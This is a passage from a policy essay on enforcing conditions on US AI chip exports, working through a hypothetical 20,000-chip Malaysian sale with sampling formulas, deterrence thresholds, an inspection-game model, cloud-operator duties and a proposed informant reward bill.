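These arrangements are also voluntary, and the companies chose whom to admit. A chip seller's government would need evaluators who must report breaches and whom the company cannot remove because it is unhappy with them. ZTE's compliance coordinator had similar protection, but ZTE accepted this only after the United States had cut it off from its suppliers.

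It would probably be easier to find enough resident evaluators than enough chip inspectors, because few companies train the most advanced models, while the chips are spread over many sites. Finding a team that the host country accepts would be harder. An Emirati or Malaysian developer might refuse to let Americans read its internal messages, just as India refused to admit weapons inspectors to its operational bases. A joint team could help, with some members from the host country's safety institute and a rule that both governments receive the same report.

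### Customers two steps away

In the Malaysian sale described at the start, the American manufacturer has a contract with the data centre. Suppose the data centre rents its chips to a developer in Singapore. The developer trains the model and decides when to release it, but has promised the manufacturer nothing.

For years, American export law gave BIS little control over customers that rented chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. These customers therefore received no controlled goods to which BIS could attach a condition.

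The usual reply is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make the data-centre operator answerable for its customers. The operator has the chips, signs the rental contracts and can cut off a customer at once. BIS took this approach in its November 2026 rule, which makes the data centre's owner or operator responsible for getting a licence for a later change of use.

An eval requirement could use the same method. The operator would promise not to rent more than a stated amount of computing power to a developer that had not agreed to the tests. It would include this restriction in its rental contracts, and customers who sublet would have to include it in theirs. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS already has the authority to restrict cloud services through licence conditions, so the requirement might not need a new law.

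An operator, like a seller, could not escape its duty by avoiding awkward questions. Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement in which BIS imposed a $140 million penalty on an exporter for violations that the exporter had reason to know were highly probable. The law firm also warns data centres that a customer's signed statement may not protect them if there are other signs of a violation.

A cloud operator could ask for a signed certificate from an approved tester and compare the hash on it with the hash of the model loaded on its servers. The operator would not have to judge whether the model was safe, and it would need much less access than if it monitored everything the customer does. The limited access matters because operators could reasonably object that they don't know what their customers are doing. Many customers choose a cloud service because it promises not to look at their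 work, and the protected hardware that makes attested tests possible also hides that work from the operator.

Some customers may be unable to accept American conditions. Morgan Lewis notes that Chinese companies may not be able to acknowledge in a contract that American export law applies to them, and suggests asking both sides to share accurate information instead. A rental contract could similarly require a test certificate as a commercial term, without mentioning American law.

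The operator loses control of a model once the customer moves it elsewhere. A developer could train a model in Malaysia, copy the weights and release it from servers in another country. The November rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, so BIS can no longer use it to track models after they leave.

The operator could hold the weights until the model has passed its tests. This would work best for models too large to copy unnoticed. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about 2 terabytes. An operator that limits and records outgoing traffic should notice a transfer of that size. A determined customer could still compress the file, send it out slowly or carry it out on a hard drive, as the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 reportedly planned to do. The operator would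 therefore also need to control who can connect a drive to its servers.

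## A worked example: how much checking a 20,000-chip sale needs

A safety certificate or a usage log covers only the chips that are still in the data centre, so somebody also has to check that the chips are there. To see how much checking this takes, suppose the Malaysian company buys 20,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, in 2,500 servers of eight, and promises not to resell them. At about $400,000 a server, it pays $1 billion. The buyer and its contract are invented, but the prices come from press reports.

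### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip to notice that many are missing. Suppose d of the N chips have gone and the inspector picks n serial numbers at random. Any one missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all d stay out is about (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the largest chance of failure the inspector will accept, then:

(1 − n/N)^d = β

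n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Nuclear inspectors plan their samples with this formula. For a 95% chance of catching the diversion of 500 chips, β is 0.05:

n = 20,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/500)) ≈ 120

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that having one chip sent in by post and examining it costs about $200, excluding the programme's fixed costs.

| Missing chips | Checks for 95% detection | Cost at $200 each |
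|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | $6,000 |
| 500 | 120 | $24,000 |
| 100 | 591 | $118,000 |
| 8 | 6,247 | $1.2 million |
| 1 | 19,000 | $3.8 million |

Even the most expensive of these checks costs less than 0.4% of the price of the chips. Staff time is a tighter limit. CNAS assumed that one office could handle 1,000 chips a year, so looking for eight missing chips would occupy six offices for a year.

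The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the sale. The same 120 checks would catch the loss of 2.5% of a million chips. Officials therefore have to choose a significant quantity for the sale, meaning how large a loss matters.

CNAS designed its programme to detect the loss of 10,000 chips among a million worldwide. It used a slightly different formula, which allows an inspector to draw the same chip twice, and found that 229 checks would give 90% confidence. To keep that confidence for every six-month period, BIS would have to check about one chip in 2,000 each year. At that rate the Malaysian buyer would face ten checks a year, which would have a 22% chance of catching a diversion of 500 chips.

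CNAS also wanted to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, but its sample is far too small to confirm that. If 500 chips were missing from a million, a 90% chance of finding at least one of them would take about 4,600 checks, twenty times as many as CNAS's sample. CNAS suggests checking risky buyers more often and trusted ones less, which would help if BIS can tell them apart.

### Substitutes and staged visits

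The formula assumes that the inspector recognises a missing chip whenever its number comes up. A buyer could instead leave a broken or relabelled chip in its place. If the inspector recognises a substitute only one time in five, each check is worth a fifth as much, and catching the diversion of 500 takes about 600 checks:

n = 120 ÷ 0.2 = 600

A small diversion can go undetected even if every chip is inspected. If the buyer has replaced eight chips, an inspector who examines all 20,000 has only an 83% chance of spotting at least one substitute (1 − 0.8⁸), because each check has an 80% chance of missing one. It makes more sense to spend the money on a better test, such as switching the chip on and asking for an attestation, than on more checks of the same kind.

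A staged inspection, like the one alleged in the Supermicro case, is worse because the errors are no longer independent. If the whole warehouse is fake and inspectors only read labels, the six-hundredth server looks as genuine as the first. If inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting the staging, their chance of catching the buyer stays at 30% however many labels they read.

### What 500 chips are worth in China

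A buyer tempted to resell chips will weigh the gain against the risk. The gain depends on prices in China, which rose steeply in 2026.

A B300 server cost about 4 million yuan around the end of 2025 and more than twice that by June, according to Financial Times interviews with Chinese chip traders relayed in TechNews 科技新報's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) gives a June price of over 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, compared with about $400,000 in the United States. The black-market price had reached $3 million by early December, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026).

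| Date | Price of an eight-chip B300 server in China | Gain from reselling 500 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | $0.55 million | $9 million |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $44 million |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $163 million |

These gains assume that the Malaysian company paid $400,000 for each server. The American price may be higher now. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports servers on offer for up to $3.4 million, which it describes as five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000. Using a price in that range would lower the December gain by about a tenth.

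The December figure probably overstates what a smuggler would earn. Resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that they had no B300 servers left and were steering customers to older chips. The asking price of an out-of-stock product is weak evidence of what anyone pays. However, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relayed a claim that thousands of B300s had gone up for sale after the November rule. Perhaps those sold quickly, or the two reports concern different sellers.

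Rents are another reason for doubt. B300s rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November. If that is the price of one chip, a server in constant use would bring in about $500,000 a year, and a buyer who paid $3 million for it would need six years to recover the money at American rents. Rents in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, but the price of a server had almost tripled since June. A buyer at $3 million must expect much higher rents than Americans pay, or be buying for reasons other than profit.

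The Malaysian company would also have to share the gain with brokers and shippers. And Nvidia says it won't service or support B300 systems it finds in restricted places, so those systems should be worth less than legal ones.

### What the buyer could lose

Let G be the buyer's gain if nobody discovers the diversion, L its loss if it is caught and punished, and p the chance of that happening. Cheating pays, on average, when:

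(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as:

p < G ÷ (G + L)

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The company paid $25 million for the 500 chips, so the maximum civil fine would be $50 million if BIS counted only those chips. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million for each violation and up to 20 years in prison.

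Collecting from a Malaysian company with no American assets would be harder, so it is safer to rely on things the United States already controls. Suppose the contract puts 5% of the price, or $50 million, in an American escrow account, and the company expects to make $100 million from chips it hopes to buy over the next few years. Both amounts are invented.

| What the buyer really loses | L | Chance of punishment needed, June prices | Chance of punishment needed, December prices |
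|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | $50 million | 47% | 76% |
| Deposit and future supply | $150 million | 23% | 52% |
| Deposit, future supply and full fine | $200 million | 18% | 45% |

Around December 2025, when the gain was only $9 million, a 6% chance of losing the deposit and future supply would have been enough. A licence written then with a fixed deposit and a fixed number of visits would have become much weaker within a year. BIS could tie the deposit to the black-market price, or at least review it when that price jumps.

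The loss of future supply is also the least certain part of L. ZTE regained access to its suppliers after 89 days, and a buyer that hopes for similar treatment will count only part of the $100 million as a loss.

Deterring the buyer can take fewer checks than catching it reliably. With honest checks and certain punishment, about 24 checks would give a 45% chance of discovering that 500 chips were missing, while a 95% chance would take 120. But p is the chance of punishment, so it falls if checks are dishonest or punishment is uncertain. If 120 checks have a 95% chance of finding that chips are missing, and BIS acts on only half of the bad results, p falls to about 48%. At December prices, that would not deter a buyer with $150 million to lose.

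### Stealing only a few

A cautious buyer might resell one chip instead of 500, hoping that the sample would miss it. It would gain $325,000 and risk the same $150 million. This pays only if the chance of punishment is below about 0.2%:

0.325 ÷ (0.325 + 150) ≈ 0.0022

If one of the 20,000 chips is missing, checking 44 gives a 0.22% chance of picking it, which is slightly more than enough to make the theft unprofitable. Larger thefts don't pay either, because the chance of discovery rises fast enough to outweigh the extra gain. A sample of 44 could therefore deter the theft of a single chip, even though catching it reliably would take 19,000 checks.

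This works only if BIS would really take $50 million and cut off a customer over one missing chip. Few officials would, and honest buyers would be foolish to sign such a contract without an allowance for accidents. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, about 90 of the 20,000 chips would fail annually, so a buyer that didn't have to return failed chips could sell 90 working ones and report them as broken. If the contract requires their return, the penalty could rise with the number of chips the buyer can't account for, starting high enough that even a small theft would lose money on average.

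### As the chips age

One would expect the temptation to fade as newer chips come out. If the December gain of $163 million halved every year, the chance of punishment needed to deter the buyer would fall as follows, with L fixed at $150 million:

| Years after the sale | Gain from 500 chips | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $163 million | 52% |
| 1 | $81 million | 35% |
| 2 | $41 million | 21% |
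| 3 | $20 million | 12% |

But L can also shrink. If the contract returns the deposit after three years and the company now plans to buy chips from someone else, it may have only $20 million left to lose. The chance needed is then 50%, almost what it was at the start.

Prices do not always fall as chips age, either. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. They still cost far less than a B300 server, but the increase shows that a crackdown on new chips can make old ones more attractive to smuggle. A timetable that reduces checks every year would not have accounted for this increase.

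Policy could also quickly reduce the gain. President Trump has suggested allowing Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once newer hardware is available. A legal supply would remove much of the reason to pay smugglers. Large Chinese companies have also begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips, according to Reuters reporting that 方 cites.

### The inspection game

The threshold treats p as fixed, but the government decides how often to check, and its decision depends partly on how much cheating it expects. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed a version for arms control agreements in 1962. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed the later work in *Inspection Games* (2002).

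In the simplest version, BIS either checks the sale or doesn't, and the buyer either complies or diverts 500 chips. Suppose a check always finds the diversion. The buyer's payoffs below are in millions of dollars, at December prices and with L at $200 million. BIS's payoffs are in invented points. It loses 1 point if it checks and 20 if a diversion goes undetected.

| | Buyer complies | Buyer diverts |
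|---|---|---|
| **BIS checks** | BIS −1, buyer 0 | BIS −1, buyer −200 |
| **BIS doesn't check** | BIS 0, buyer 0 | BIS −20, buyer +163 |

Neither side can settle on a single course. If BIS always checked, the buyer would comply, and BIS would be wasting its money. If BIS never checked, the buyer would cheat. In equilibrium both act unpredictably, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing course. BIS checks 45% of the time, which is G ÷ (G + L) again. The buyer cheats at a rate q that makes checking and not checking equally costly for BIS:

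1 = 20 × q, so q = 5%

In this model, the buyer's rate of cheating doesn't depend on its own gains and losses, so a higher penalty reduces how often BIS needs to check, but not how often the buyer cheats. Doubling L to $400 million would let BIS check only 29% of the time, but the buyer would still cheat 5% of the time.

What does change the rate of cheating is the inspector's own interest. Suppose finding a breach costs the government another 10 points, because it embarrasses an ally or upsets a trade deal, as in several of the arms cases. Then:

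1 + 10 × q = 20 × q, so q = 10%

At 15 points the buyer cheats 20% of the time. At 19 points or more, checking never leaves the government better off, so the government stops checking and the buyer always cheats. Officials who dread finding a breach will therefore face more breaches, even if the licence sets a very large penalty.

A government can avoid this result by committing in advance to a rate of checks. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir also analyse this case. If BIS announces that it will check half of all such sales, and the buyer believes it, cheating loses money on average and the buyer complies. BIS then has to keep checking buyers it expects to be honest, which will look wasteful at budget reviews. The announcement would be easier to believe if the licence specified the number of checks and an agency that gains nothing from the sale carried them out.

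Dresher's version adds timing. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in a year divided into two halves, and the buyer can see whether the visit has happened. If the inspector gains as much by catching a cheat as it loses by missing one, it should visit in the first half with a probability of only one in three, because after an early visit the buyer knows it can cheat for the rest of the year without being caught. BIS could avoid this by choosing each month's visits at random, so that a buyer inspected in March might be inspected again in April.

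### Paying informants

Inspectors may miss a staged warehouse, but the people who staged it know what they did. Suppose a scheme needs ten people who understand it, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If inspectors have a separate 30% chance of detecting the staging, the combined chance rises to about 76%. These numbers are guesses, and conspirators who are relatives or all share in the profits will not decide independently whether to inform. Still, more people have to know about a bigger deception, so informants are most useful where sampling is weakest.

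The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would set up a reward programme at BIS. An informant whose information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Foreigners could qualify, which matters because most of the witnesses would be abroad. Informants could report anonymously, though BIS could ask for their names before paying. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation.

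On a $50 million fine, the award would be $5 million to $15 million, a life-changing sum for a warehouse worker. But the award depends on what BIS collects, so the informant gets nothing if the Malaysian company never pays. Even if the company pays, the bill makes the award discretionary. A deposit could fix the collection problem if the contract treated it as a suspended fine, as in ZTE's settlement, because BIS would already be able to reach the money. Forfeiting the deposit might not be enough on its own, since the bill calculates awards only from fines.

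The bill also generally excludes information that compliance and internal audit staff learn through their work, though they are often the first to see false paperwork. They can qualify in some cases, including when they reported the problem inside the company at least 120 days earlier or reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation. The delay gives honest companies a chance to correct themselves, but servers can leave a warehouse in days. An informant who loses their job can sue in an American court for reinstatement and double back pay, but a technician in Johor would find it hard to use that right against a local employer.

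The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 22 May 2026). A House committee approved a companion bill by 43 to 1 in April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), but the full House does not appear to have voted on either version. The bill is not among the three chip bills that Semafor says conservative groups wanted in the annual defence bill. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

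### Where the numbers mislead

The threshold is meant for a trader who wants money. A government that wants chips for its military or its leading AI laboratory may not care whether $3 million is a sensible price for a server, and it can compensate a front company for a lost deposit. No affordable deposit would deter such a buyer, but checks could still reveal the diversion and stop the next shipment. One Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan, so China is not the only state to consider.

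A company's managers and shareholders also have different incentives. A manager could keep a $2 million bribe while the shareholders bore the $50 million loss. The manager could go to prison, but only if American prosecutors could get hold of them.

The least reliable number is p. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of chip smuggling comes to light, but in some of those cases nobody has been punished. If buyers did face a 25% chance of punishment and had $150 million to lose, cheating would have been slightly unprofitable at June prices and very profitable at December prices. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* reports that the scale of shipments to China was still unknown after Jensen Huang's testimony to Congress in December. Without knowing how many chips were smuggled, nobody can calculate the share that officials caught.

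BIS could measure part of p directly by testing its own inspectors. At a cooperating data centre, it could replace 50 chips with convincing replicas and send in a team that had not been told. A few dozen such trials would show roughly how often inspectors recognise a substitute, and BIS could use that measured rate instead of the one-in-five guess. The trials would be cheap and would not need Beijing's permission, but they would not show how often real buyers cheat.
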